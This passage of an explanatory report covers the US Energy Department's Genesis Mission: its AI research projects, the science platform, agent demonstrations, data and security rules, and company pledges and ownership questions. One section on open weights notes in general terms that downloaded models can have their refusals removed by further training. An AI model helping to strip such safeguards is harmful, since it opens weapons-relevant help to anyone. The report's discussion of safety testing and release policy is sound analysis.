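The twin would succeed if, before each pulse, it predicted temperatures and disruptions more accurately than existing programs do. The company has only one SPARC, so it cannot run the same campaign with and without the twin. But it can record both sets of predictions in advance and compare them with the results. A more practical measure is the number of pulses SPARC needs to reach its target performance.

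### One system for many accelerators

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the Multi-office Accelerator Team Core, or MOAT-Core, which is developing a shared AI system to run and design particle accelerators. DOE's laboratories use accelerators to produce X-rays and to study particle and nuclear physics. A large accelerator has hundreds or thousands of magnets and other components that operators must adjust to keep the beam narrow and stable. The best settings change as equipment warms up or ages.

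Ten magnets with ten possible settings each have ten billion combinations, and testing them all at one a second would take more than 300 years. A common alternative is *Bayesian optimization*. The software tries a few combinations and uses the results to train a surrogate model, which predicts the beam quality for all the others and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a combination whose predicted quality is either very good or very uncertain, updates the model and repeats. This often finds a good combination in a hundred tries or fewer. The same method can improve the design of a new accelerator, using a simulation in place of the real beam.

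Individual laboratories already use such methods, but sharing them is new. Each accelerator has its own layout, control software and safety limits, so a model trained on one may be inaccurate for another. The system would need a common way to read and change settings, and limits that the AI cannot override.

One test of MOAT-Core is whether its system tunes a beam faster than experienced operators and gives visiting scientists more hours of usable beam each year. A second laboratory should also be able to adopt the system with much less work than building its own would take. If every site still needs a specialist team to rebuild the models, MOAT-Core will have produced several good local tools but not a shared system.

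### A larger database of RNA structures

The University of California San Diego leads a project to expand the database of known RNA structures fivefold and train AI models on it. RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units, carries genetic instructions and helps control when genes are active. The chain folds back on itself, and its shape affects what it does. Scientists can read the order of the units cheaply, but finding the shape is much harder. DOE hopes the AI models will help engineers design hardier crops and useful microbes.

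The project follows the example of proteins, whose shapes AI models learned to predict from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. The public archive that holds those structures has far fewer with RNA, and many of those are near-duplicates. Chemical probing can add data quickly. A reagent marks unpaired bases, and a sequencing machine then finds the marks in thousands of different RNAs at once, but this does not show the full three-dimensional shape. Electron microscopy of frozen samples can show the shape, but it takes much longer for each molecule.

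The only number in DOE's descriptions of these four projects is a fivefold increase in RNA structure data. The increase is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how useful the data are. If RNA models improved with more data at the same rate as the chemist's battery model, five times as much data would cut a 20 percent error to about 13 percent. The gain would be smaller if most of the new structures resembled old ones.

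A better test would be to train the same model on the old database and on the new one, then compare how well the two versions predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The final step is to design an RNA, such as one that switches on a gene during drought, and see whether it works in a living plant. That could easily take longer than three years.

### Lattice calculations in particle physics

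Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, and of the gluons that bind them. Its equations are too hard to solve exactly for a proton, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice. A grid with 64 points along each side and 128 steps in time has about 34 million points, and describing the gluons on it takes roughly a billion numbers.

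A computer can't add up every possible arrangement of those numbers, so it generates arrangements at random, with the likelier ones appearing more often, calculates the quantity of interest for each, and takes the average. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent arrangements, so an answer ten times as precise needs 100 times as many. Standard programs make each arrangement by slightly changing the previous one. On finer grids, which are closer to real space, the arrangements change so slowly that the computer needs many more steps to produce an independent one.

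MIT leads the Phase II project to combine AI with these calculations. MIT physicists helped develop one approach, which trains a generative model to propose a completely new arrangement each time. The proposals won't have exactly the right probabilities, but a second step can correct them.

Suppose there are only two arrangements, A and B, and the theory gives A a probability of 75 percent and B 25 percent, but the model proposes each half the time. The program always accepts a move from B to A but accepts only a third of the proposed moves from A to B. In the long run, it spends exactly 75 percent of its time in A. A bad model wastes computing time because the program rejects most of its proposals, but it doesn't bias the answer, a guarantee that few other uses of AI in science have.

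This makes success unusually easy to define. The AI method should produce the same results as the standard one, within statistical error, using less total computer time, including the time spent training the model. Scale is the hard part, because small errors in a billion numbers add up, and a model that works well on a small grid may have nearly all its proposals rejected on a large one. The most convincing result would be a calculation on a grid so fine that the standard method could not finish it on the same supercomputer.

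## The platform shown in July 2026: how it works and who may use it

On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) showed a recorded video demonstration of the American Science and Security Platform at a summit in a Washington hotel. The same day, it named the first 278 teams from its research competition, who were to use the platform. The video played just before lunch, after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The room was full and the audience applauded, though some were a little disappointed that the demonstration was not live.

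The video's main message was that researchers could start work quickly. A researcher picks an AI model, generates a key and begins, with "no waiting on procurement". The platform would also offer agents that run simulations, datasets from the national laboratories, and tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other programs. Researchers could also add their own tools. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said the platform "levels the playing field", because a small college would get the same commercial models as a large laboratory.

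A recording is weak evidence that software works, because its makers can choose a run that went well and cut out the waiting. Jens Dilling, who directs the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia, said he was seeing the platform for the first time, although his staff had built parts of it. He found it "very impressive". DOE promised all 342 institutions on the winning teams access to the platform.

### Initial operating capability

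The executive order told DOE to try to demonstrate an initial operating capability on at least one national challenge by 21 August. In February the mission's director, Darío Gil, spoke of results to come during 2026, and FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) described the goal as a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use. DOE clearly made the attempt, which is all the order requires, but it is less clear whether it had a first version that scientists could use.

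The best evidence comes from a three-day meeting in April, three months before the video. More than 180 people from the American Science Cloud, the model-building consortium ModCon and their science teams met to connect their software. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) lists six live demonstrations from the meeting, several of them on the laboratories' supercomputers. Two came from teams working on national challenges. In one, agents from the nuclear power project Prometheus searched the cloud's data catalog and sent questions to AI models. In the other, a critical minerals team loaded its data into the catalog.

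However, the people doing this were mostly laboratory specialists, and the platform's developers were in the same room. Six days after the July video, the American Science Cloud website still described what the platform would do "once deployed" and said science teams were using "early prototypes".

By the deadline, DOE had a prototype that insiders could use for parts of at least two challenges. That satisfies a lenient reading of the order, but falls short if the order means that an ordinary research team could take one problem from a hypothesis to an experiment on the platform.

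### One researcher's task, step by step

Suppose the battery chemist now works at a university and leads a project funded by a Phase I award, one of the smaller awards in the competition. The table compares what laboratory staff had working in spring 2026 with what the platform offered funded teams in late October.

| Step | Laboratory staff, spring | Funded teams, late October |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | works, with a separate account at each facility | works for approved teams |
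| Choose a model | works | works |
| Find data | works for some teams | planned |
| Let an agent run simulations | works in demonstrations | planned |
| Send a job to an instrument | in development | not in the user instructions |
| Check the result | works in demonstrations | planned |

Signing in requires several approvals. The chemist first fills in a planning questionnaire and waits for approval to use the Model Access Gateway, the part of the platform that connects researchers to AI models. Then, according to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, the chemist applies for an account, which the cloud's staff review, and registers the project. Each student on the team also applies for an account, and the chemist approves their membership.

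The cloud accepts existing logins from eight of the 17 national laboratories. A university chemist has to create a new account, even though DOE made single sign-on a centerpiece of the July demonstration. Oak Ridge's Gina Tourassi told FedScoop that the obstacles to single sign-on were administrative as well as technical. Each laboratory has to trust the others' identity checks. In May, Corley had called a single login "critical for scale", because users still needed a separate account at each facility.

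Next, the chemist generates a key, a long password that software sends with every request, and chooses a model. The Department of Energy's July setup card, *OpenCode CLI* (2026), lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Mistral. The chemist doesn't need a contract with any of these companies. Using the gateway's chat page counts against the project's allocation.

The gateway also offers open models that run on DOE's supercomputers, as Childers noted in May. This service is far from its planned size. DOE's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April, promises to serve "trillions of tokens per minute". In one test that Corley reports, 2,048 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes with a mid-sized open model, or 40 million a minute. Even one trillion tokens per minute would be 25,000 times that rate. Newer chips and better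 software will help, but closing most of the gap would require much more hardware.

The chemist would like to search every laboratory's electrolyte measurements at once. Data already in tables can enter the catalog quickly. In April, the critical minerals team uploaded 95 table files, and software worked out their structure and turned them into 90 searchable tables in under two hours. This test gives little indication of how quickly old X-ray images could be added when their sample details are in a paper notebook. Funded teams cannot yet search for data through the gateway. At the end of October, the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page listed data discovery among features that were "planned but not yet active", although the cloud's FAQ describes it as something the gateway already provides.

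The fourth step, handing simulations to an agent, produced the most striking results in spring. Someone typed a one-line request to train a model on Polaris, an Argonne supercomputer. In under two minutes, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the program, transferred the files, submitted the job, monitored it and reported the result. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, a standard student exercise, so it tested the connections between systems rather than the agent's scientific ability. A second agent had the harder task of moving an AI program called MATEY from Frontier to Polaris. It fixed six errors and ran the training in 55 minutes without human help.

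A third demonstration is closest to what the chemist needs. A team from ISAAC, a project led by the SLAC laboratory in California, used an agent to submit calculations to a supercomputer at Berkeley. The calculations used VASP, a program that works out the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The team got the process running from scratch in about two hours.

These agents also sometimes could not tell a stalled job from a running one. With 2,000 electrolytes to simulate, an agent might wait for days on a job that had stalled, or resubmit one that was still running and use up the project's computing time. Corley wanted a reliable job status signal by October.

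The gateway's chat page gives funded teams a basic agent builder, but agents that carry out whole workflows are still only planned. Researchers can instead use the instructions on the setup card to install OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on their own computers and connect it to the gateway's models. The chemist could therefore have an agent run simulations on the university's machines. Time on a DOE supercomputer probably requires another application, since the gateway is the only resource promised to Phase I projects in the sign-up instructions.

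After the simulations, the chemist wants a robot to mix the ten best electrolytes and an X-ray source to examine them. This is the least developed step. Childers lists a project to let agents guide particle accelerators in real time, and another to connect AI workflows across six X-ray and neutron facilities. Scientists at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source already use the platform, according to *American Science and Security Cloud*, an article on the light sources' shared website. Their best-known project, SYNAPS-I, analyzes images that an instrument has already taken. Sending instructions to an instrument is harder, because someone must also book it, deliver the sample and approve the experiment as safe. For now, the chemist must arrange all this directly with the laboratory.

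The last step is to check the result. In April ModCon's staff got their cloud system for scoring and ranking models working. The Prometheus team also connected its agents to a system that logs their actions, so another scientist can trace how they reached an answer. Funded teams are still waiting for the gateway's evaluation tools, but the chemist can do the most important check without them, by holding back 50 electrolytes with known freezing points and seeing how well the model predicts those freezing points.

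By late October, a university team therefore had mostly a DOE account for commercial AI models. The account saves money and paperwork, but the team could have bought similar access from the companies. The gateway still lacked the data, supercomputers and instruments that only DOE can offer.

### Keeping classified work separate

The platform is supposed to serve weapons designers as well as university chemists. In its fact sheet, the infrastructure team promises open, restricted and classified environments, with separate protection for data and models at each level, but does not explain the design. In normal government practice, classified computers are on physically separate networks. Staff can copy a model from the open side to the classified side, but moving anything back requires an official review. So a weapons designer at Livermore would use a separate copy of the platform's tools,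 which the chemist could not connect to.

Even with separate networks, an agent working only with open data could produce a result that belongs on the classified one. Facts that are harmless individually can become sensitive when combined, and agents that search hundreds of datasets are very good at combining them. Someone would have to notice such a result before it spread, and the fact sheet does not specify who would do this.

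For the catalog, ModCon has collected about 350 "cards", short descriptions of models and agents from both the civilian and weapons sides of the department. It is building a tool that uses the cards to suggest ways of combining the models. A scientist can learn from a card that a model exists without getting access to it, but for some weapons work, even the description may be too revealing to share.

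### Who gets in

In practice, the vetting the order requires has three layers: the competition's check for undue foreign influence, the cloud staff's review of each account and the project leader's approval of each team member. The Department of Energy also requires everyone on a team, including foreign citizens, to have the legal right to do the work wherever they do it. The cloud's instructions do not state what the account reviewers look for.

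Relying on project leaders is sensible because they know their own students and colleagues, but a leader with nine months to produce results has little reason to turn anyone away, so the account review has to catch most of the problems. The review will matter more as the platform grows. The Department of Energy says it will open parts of the platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies", which would bring in people it has not already checked for an award.

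### What happens to data sent to a company's model

When the chemist pastes measurements into a chat, the gateway passes them to the chosen model, which may run on a company's servers. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guidance page for funded teams, warns that permission to use a model "does not mean every project dataset may be sent to that service". The page starts with nine questions for teams to answer before connecting any data or tools. The first is what the data are, including who owns them and which agreements restrict their use. The second is whether DOE or the team's institution has approved that specific service for those data.

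Berkeley Lab has its own gateway, separate from the mission's, and its *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* bars users from sending it personal information, sensitive government information, anything under a nondisclosure agreement, or data from cooperative research agreements with companies. If the mission's gateway had the same rules, the chemist could send published measurements but not a partner company's secret recipe. Many teams would have to keep some of their most useful data away from the best models, since nearly every large project must include a company.

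DOE's introduction to the mission's gateway does not explain how long each company keeps the text it receives or whether it may train new models on that text. Business contracts for AI models commonly forbid such training, but a team with valuable data should ask before relying on that. The teams' own contracts instead cover what the partners and the government may do with a project's results. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* include a data use agreement and open and proprietary versions of the data rights.

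### Testing agents and models

The order does not require DOE to test the AI itself, but the laboratories have begun to build tools for doing so. Gil told FedScoop in February that every part of the mission had a "red team" that attacks the system with AI and a "blue team" that defends it. These teams tested the platform's cybersecurity against outsiders.

Corley describes a set of software agents from ModCon's safety group that examine each new model in turn. One reads the model's code, design and sample answers and writes a file on it for the other agents. A second measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, and a third helps explain how the model reaches them. Red and blue agents then look for weaknesses and try to fix them. A team can run these checks on a laptop or have them start automatically whenever it changes its code, which makes busy scientists more likely to use them.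 In May, the tools were still in development, and Corley gave no results.

None of this directly tests an agent that controls equipment. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, another April fact sheet, lists "executing experiments" among agents' tasks and says there will be open tests of models' safety, but it describes no test for agents that operate machines. An agent that mistakes a stalled computing job for a running one wastes computer time, while the same mistake with a furnace or a pump could injure someone.

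A reasonable test would start in a simulated laboratory, where engineers could give the agent a blocked valve or a false temperature reading and see whether it stops. They would then connect it to the real equipment, with physical limits it cannot change, such as a switch that cuts the power above a set temperature. The accelerator projects would be well placed to publish such tests, since accelerators already have automatic systems that shut off the beam. Outside the mission, American and allied security agencies have published general guidance on AI in industrial control systems. Utility Dive reports that one of its four principles concerns fail-safes, which bring a machine to a safe state when something goes wrong.

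Models that could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon need a different kind of test. Neither the models team's fact sheet nor ModCon's slides mentions one. DOE could be doing this work in secret, since a detailed account of the weapons information a model can provide could help an attacker. The department has the expertise. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that distinguished dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones 96 percent of the time in early tests.

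A filter like that works when a company runs the model and can see the conversation. It is less useful for a specialized biology model that takes in one protein sequence and returns another, because there is no conversation to read. It also doesn't work when users have their own copy of the model and can switch the filter off, as DOE's next project would allow.

### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

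A trained AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and sell access to the models. A developer that releases *open weights* lets anyone download the numbers, run the model on their own computers and train it further. The developer may still keep the training data private.

DOE launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026). Its first model is to be Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with Arcee AI, an American company that makes open-weight models. DOE and Arcee had announced the model on 22 July, the day of the platform video. Arcee found the computing power and is responsible for training the model and preparing it for release, according to *Genesis-Science-1*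 (Arcee AI, 2026). DOE's scientists help build the model and evaluate its output.

The model is meant for the untidy parts of research. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the example of a scientist who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting records, and has to decide which result to trust and what to run next. To teach a model this, developers rebuild such situations as "workbenches" that contain the original code, data, tools and failed runs. The model attempts the task many times, a scoring program or an expert grades each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to good grades.

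The battery chemist could contribute a workbench of this kind. It might contain the input files for 200 simulations, 30 of which crashed, and the measured conductivity of every liquid. The model would get the files and have to work out why the runs crashed, fix them and name the best electrolyte. The measurements would be hidden from the model and used for grading.

The Department of Energy (2026) asked universities, laboratories and companies for such workbenches, as well as scientific text, code and expert reviewers. Applications to supply text and code closed on 14 August, a week after the launch, and those selected had to deliver by 28 August. The deadline for workbenches was 25 August. DOE plans to open new rounds about every three months. Later rounds should suit most laboratories better, because laboratories need time to check who owns their data before giving it away. Applicants first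 submit only a description of their material, and DOE reviews the material's scientific value, ownership and technical quality before accepting it.

### Arguments over open release

DOE favors open weights because a laboratory can run the model inside its own network, adapt it to a narrow field and keep the same version for years. Keeping the same version matters for checking results. If the chemist publishes a finding in 2027 that depends on a company's model, and the company retires that model in 2028, nobody can repeat the work exactly. With open weights, another scientist can run the same model ten years later.

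Supporters also make a national argument. Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, argues on the Department of Energy's page about the model that a country can't be the leader in AI if all of its best models are closed. In May, Reflection AI, another American developer of open-weight models, agreed to supply the national laboratories, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quoted a stronger claim: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." That is an overstatement, since the ISAAC team ran its materials calculations with Claude, a closed model. Companies can also install closed models inside secure networks, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos in 2025. Open weights are still worth wanting because they make research easier to repeat and less dependent on a supplier.

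The main argument against release is that nobody can undo it. If a company discovers that its closed model gives dangerous help with viruses, it can block those requests the same day. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't fix their copies or see what they do with them. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals with a modest amount of further training. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse, but a determined user can put some of it back.

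A related worry is that models could leak sensitive training data. DOE will review its material for release before training, according to Arcee AI (2026). This protects against leaks of individual documents, but it helps less when a model learns a dangerous skill from thousands of documents that were each safe to publish.

How much this matters depends on the field. Genesis-Science-1 is to begin with old code, simulations, experimental analysis, materials and energy. A model that repairs Fortran programs well would be some help to a foreign weapons laboratory, but these laboratories have programmers and can already download other capable models. Biology is more worrying, because a small group needs far less equipment to grow a pathogen than to enrich uranium. Biology is on the initiative's wider list of fields, so DOE will probably face this decision with a later model if not with the first.

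DOE's planned safeguards for Genesis-Science-1 are good. The model will use only approved tools, run in a sealed-off part of the computer, and keep a record of its actions. People will approve decisions that affect safety, and the model will not get blanket access to the department's systems. But these controls are in the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Under its published review steps, DOE screens what contributors put into the model. Before releasing a model trained on biology, the department should also have specialists test the finished version with its refusals removed. If that version gives substantially more help with weapons than models that are already public, DOE should keep the weights private.

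## Agencies, companies and governments that joined

Dozens of companies, including Arcee AI, have promised the Genesis Mission models, computing or expertise. About 15 federal agencies and the government of Japan have also joined. The totals in official announcements mix non-binding promises with awards that researchers can already spend, so they can't be compared directly.

### Agreements with 24 organizations

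On 18 December 2025, less than four weeks after the signing, Wright, Gil and Kratsios met industry representatives at the White House. The Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations the same day. All are companies except XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs technology prizes.

| Main business | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Chips | AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel, Nvidia |
| Computers and cloud services | Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
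| General AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| AI for materials and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Software, consulting and prizes | Accenture, DrivenData, Palantir, XPRIZE |

Project Prometheus is a start-up and has no connection to Idaho National Laboratory's nuclear project of the same name.

The 24 signed memorandums of understanding, which normally record what two parties hope to do together. Such a memorandum does not oblige either party to pay or deliver anything, and either can withdraw. To lend a laboratory 1,000 chips, for example, a company would still need a contract with the laboratory covering the dates, the costs and the ownership of the results. DOE's announcement fits this pattern. It describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating" and mentions no sums, machines or deadlines.

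Some of the agreements gave a new name to existing work, although Kratsios called them "24 new research partnerships". According to DOE, each signatory had either answered a request for information or already had a project with the department or its laboratories. AMD, for example, was already supplying the chips for Lux.

### The Consortium

DOE also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body in which companies, universities and others share expertise and meet in working groups. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) dates its founding to February 2026, while *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) dates it to May and gives it more than 340 members by July. February is more likely, because the Consortium was offering to find partners for applicants to the research competition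 before the 28 April application deadline. The figure of 340 matches the number of institutions on the first 278 winning teams, and both counts include 157 companies and 142 universities.

Officials put the Consortium's actual membership at about 40 organizations in July, and Gil put it at around 70 in November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gil said the scale had surprised him. But even if all 40 July members had been on winning teams, nearly nine in ten institutions on those teams would have been outside the Consortium. Most researchers take part through the competition, and the Consortium is more a place for suppliers, laboratories and agencies to meet.

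### More than $5 billion from federal agencies

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission. The table lists the largest commitments described in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026). The DOE figure is an estimate based on the size of the awards, because Smith gives a sum only for the nuclear project.

| Agency | Amount | Purpose |
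|---|---|---|
| Department of War | more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027 | AI for defense research, including a biosecurity project with Lawrence Livermore |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $380 million | 20 automated laboratories, with the Astera Institute, a private science funder |
| NSF | up to $100 million | datasets prepared for AI |
| NSF | more than $80 million | systems for linking data |
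| DOE | roughly $200 million to $270 million | the first 278 projects, including $60 million for nuclear power |

Together these come to about $2.3 billion, a little under half of the total. Almost two-thirds of that comes from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The military thus provides a large part of the mission's announced money, though officials usually describe the mission in terms of energy and discovery.

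Other agencies bring data and research problems as well as money. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the work on chronic disease and childhood cancer, and the National Institutes of Health runs a "Bio Genesis Mission" to speed up drug discovery. NASA joined on the day of the announcement (NASA, 2026), eight months after Cowing complained that the mission had left the agency out. It contributes two challenges and more than 150 petabytes of data from its spacecraft and other missions. Sharing the data costs NASA little because taxpayers have already paid to collect it, but preparing it for AI will take staff and money.

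### How much of the $5 billion was new

Kratsios told the House science committee on 22 July that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, which means the mission was to get a larger share of a smaller total.

The competition that DOE opened in March used money Congress had already approved. The Department of War said only that it was "on track" to commit $1.3 billion for fiscal year 2027, which had not begun. That is about a quarter of the $5 billion. NSF announced its three investments while lawmakers were asking Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up. He said he did not know the details.

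The $5 billion is therefore best read as money that agencies already had or expected to get, rather than an addition to federal research funding. It is harder to tell how much of it changed purpose. Suppose NSF had always planned to spend $80 million on data systems. Counting that toward the mission would change little except the label, though it might help agencies coordinate. If NSF instead took the $80 million from ordinary chemistry grants, total spending would be the same, but the country would be choosing to do more AI research and less chemistry. Finding out which happened would require comparing each program with the agency's earlier budget plans.

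Adding up successive announcements also exaggerates the total. In March, DOE announced $293.76 million for its competition, and in July the White House counted the winning projects toward its commitments. In October, the White House announced another package of more than $6 billion, but $2.4 billion of that came from companies, and another $1 billion came from universities, industry and the state of Georgia for scientific computing and training in that state.

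### $2.4 billion from 11 companies

The White House announced the company pledges on 8 October 2026, at a summit in Washington. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, lists all 11:

| Pledge | Companies | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Nvidia | $1 billion |
| $500 million | AMD | $500 million |
| $200 million | OpenAI | $200 million |
| $150 million each | Anthropic, Google | $300 million |
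| $100 million each | AMP, Emerald AI | $200 million |
| $50 million each | Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $200 million |

Seven of these companies, which account for $2.1 billion of the total, had signed memorandums in December, so at least some of the early agreements led to more specific commitments. The other 17 signatories are not on the October list, although Microsoft had separately pledged $60 million in July. Adding that pledge brings the total to $2.46 billion, which probably explains why Wilkinson put industry's total at $2.5 billion in November.

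The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits for the Consortium, which supports the work of more than 15 agencies. Some have qualifications that the total doesn't show. Nvidia's $1 billion covers five years, an average of $200 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Amazon promised "up to" $50 million in cloud credits, so it could give less and still keep its promise.

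Of the $60 million Microsoft pledged, $40 million is cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years. The other $20 million pays for engineering and for help in adopting Microsoft's services, which is useful to laboratories but is also a way cloud companies win customers. Burt called the pledge "a mere drop in the bucket". If the first 278 teams shared the credits equally, each would get about $48,000 a year.

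### Why credits are not cash

The companies' $2.4 billion is in credits, which let the holder use a company's services up to a stated value. Companies normally calculate that value at their list prices. At face value, the credits total eight times the money in DOE's research competition.

The value of a gift of cloud credits depends on how it is measured. Suppose a cloud company gives the battery chemist $100,000 in credits and lists a chip at $4 an hour, so the credits buy 25,000 hours. A press release would use the $100,000 figure. A large customer such as DOE might have negotiated a price of $2.50 an hour and paid $62,500 for the same hours. If running the chip costs the company $1.50 an hour, the gift costs it $37,500. If the chemist uses only 10,000 hours before the credits expire, the gift saves DOE $25,000.

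The gap can be wider for software, because once a company has written a simulation program, another license costs it almost nothing, whatever the list price. Donated hardware, however, costs the recipient money to run. A thousand chips like those in Lux would draw 1.4 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1 million a year, not counting cooling, a building and staff.

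Cash is also more flexible than cloud credit. The chemist's project might need a technician to maintain the robot, and cloud credit can't pay a salary. That limits how far the pledges can make up for cuts to research grants, which pay mostly for people.

The shortage of AI chips complicates the comparison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), pointed out that cloud companies already had too little computing power to meet demand, and that it was unclear how they would reserve any for scientists. A credit is worth little to a team that waits months for an available machine. But a company that does reserve chips during a shortage gives up sales at close to full price, so its gift costs it nearly as much as it claims. Whether the companies are being generous therefore depends more on whether they guarantee capacity than on the $2.4 billion figure.

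### What the companies gain

Donors mainly gain users. A graduate student who learns to run experiments with one company's agent will probably ask for it in their next job. Laboratories also build software around the tools they have, which makes them more likely to buy those tools later. Cloud companies give credits to start-ups for the same reason.

Companies also learn from scientific work where their products fail. For example, agents on the platform sometimes could not tell a stalled computing job from a running one, and a developer who learns of this can fix it for every customer. A company can benefit in this way without training on the laboratory's data. Permission to train on that data would be worth far more, but a pledge of credits does not by itself include it.

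Companies that joined may also win contracts. Nvidia and AMD supply the chips for all four of DOE's new AI supercomputers, and they made almost 63 percent of the October pledges. Both would gain if DOE bought more machines like these. In the research competition, a company that helps a team show an advantage in Phase I may get a paid role in a much larger Phase II project.

The gifts can still help science. A chemist can get a useful result from free computing even if the company donated it for marketing. But that motive gives companies reason to favor fields with many potential customers, such as drug discovery, over the cleanup of radioactive waste.

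### Who owns a discovery

The executive order directed DOE to write policies on ownership and licensing, but many of the rules come from older law and depend on the kind of agreement.

Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university, nonprofit or small company can usually own what it invents with a federal grant. The government keeps a free license to use the invention, and in some circumstances can require the owner to license it to others. In a cooperative research and development agreement between a laboratory and a company, each side generally owns what its staff invent. The company can negotiate an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field, and the two sides can keep results confidential for up to five years.

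Outside scientists can generally use DOE's user facilities for free if they publish their results. Those who pay the full cost can keep their data private, much like customers of the paid half of Lux. DOE's research competition uses "other transaction" agreements for winners outside the laboratories. Bayh-Dole does not automatically apply to these agreements, so their terms determine who owns what.

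The company that supplied the AI model will usually have no claim to the output, because business contracts for the leading models generally give those rights to the customer. It is harder to determine whether anyone can patent an invention that came mostly from a machine. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and still requires a human to have conceived the complete invention.

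If the chemist asks an agent for an electrolyte that works at −40 °C, and the robot confirms that the agent's first formula does, the chemist may be unable to patent it, because no human had the idea. The chemist has a much better case for a patent after noticing that the salt in one failed candidate would suit the solvent in another, and asking the robot to test the combination. Teams that hope for patents therefore have a reason to record who thought of what. A company that doubts it can get a patent may prefer to keep the formula as a trade secret, which is the opposite of the open, checkable science that Gil and Moler called for when the mission began.

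### Dependence and conflicts of interest

If the chemist's team builds its whole workflow around one company's agent and the free credits run out after three years, the team has to pay the going rate or rebuild the workflow. A company could also withdraw a model or change its terms in the middle of a project.

DOE has some protection against this. It said in December 2025 that anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one maker's technology. The gateway offers models from several companies, so a team can often switch models by changing a setting and repeating its tests. Open models such as Genesis-Science-1 would give laboratories a fallback that no supplier can withdraw.

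Switching chips is harder than switching models, since programmers often tune scientific software to one maker's hardware. But DOE's laboratories have more practice at switching chips than most customers. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, and many of the department's large simulation programs already run on both. The risk of dependence is probably greatest for small university teams, which have neither the laboratories' programmers nor the money to replace expired credits.

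Conflicts of interest are another concern. Suppliers sit in Consortium working groups with the agencies that might buy from them, so they can influence decisions about what the mission needs. ModCon, which builds the mission's models, also tests and ranks models. A laboratory that relies on a company's free computing may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about that company. Federal ethics law bars officials from handling matters that affect their own finances, but it does little about a laboratory's interest in keeping a donor happy.

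Supporters can reply that DOE needs the companies that make the best chips and models, along with their specialists' advice, to build a useful platform. Gil defended the partnerships partly on financial grounds: "Everybody can contribute, but there's no doubt we're limited." Having several donors also helps, because rivals such as Nvidia and AMD have reason to object if DOE favors one of them. But they could all benefit from the same bad advice, such as telling DOE to buy more computing when a field mainly lacks good measurements. DOE could reduce this risk at little expense by publishing the terms of each pledge and having people with no stake in the credits run the tests.

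### The partnership with Japan

In June 2026, a month before the federal commitments, DOE and Japan announced a $1 billion partnership. Smith counts it among the earlier steps in the mission's expansion. The partnership came sooner than Omaar had expected when Trump signed the order.

Japan is a natural partner because it has the Fugaku supercomputer, the world's fastest from 2020 to 2022, and hosts JT-60SA, a large experimental tokamak that could supply plasma data for fusion models. The partnership's funding equals Nvidia's pledge, but the two are not comparable if the governments pay for staff and experiments while Nvidia gives tools and credits. As with the federal total, the money adds to research only if the two governments would not have spent it on similar work anyway.

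The arrangement will also test the platform's security rules. Japanese scientists would need access to American data and models to contribute much, and export controls apply even to allies. Foreign institutions can join teams in the research competition but cannot lead them. A partnership between governments may need looser terms if both are paying.

### From AI to "Super Intelligence"

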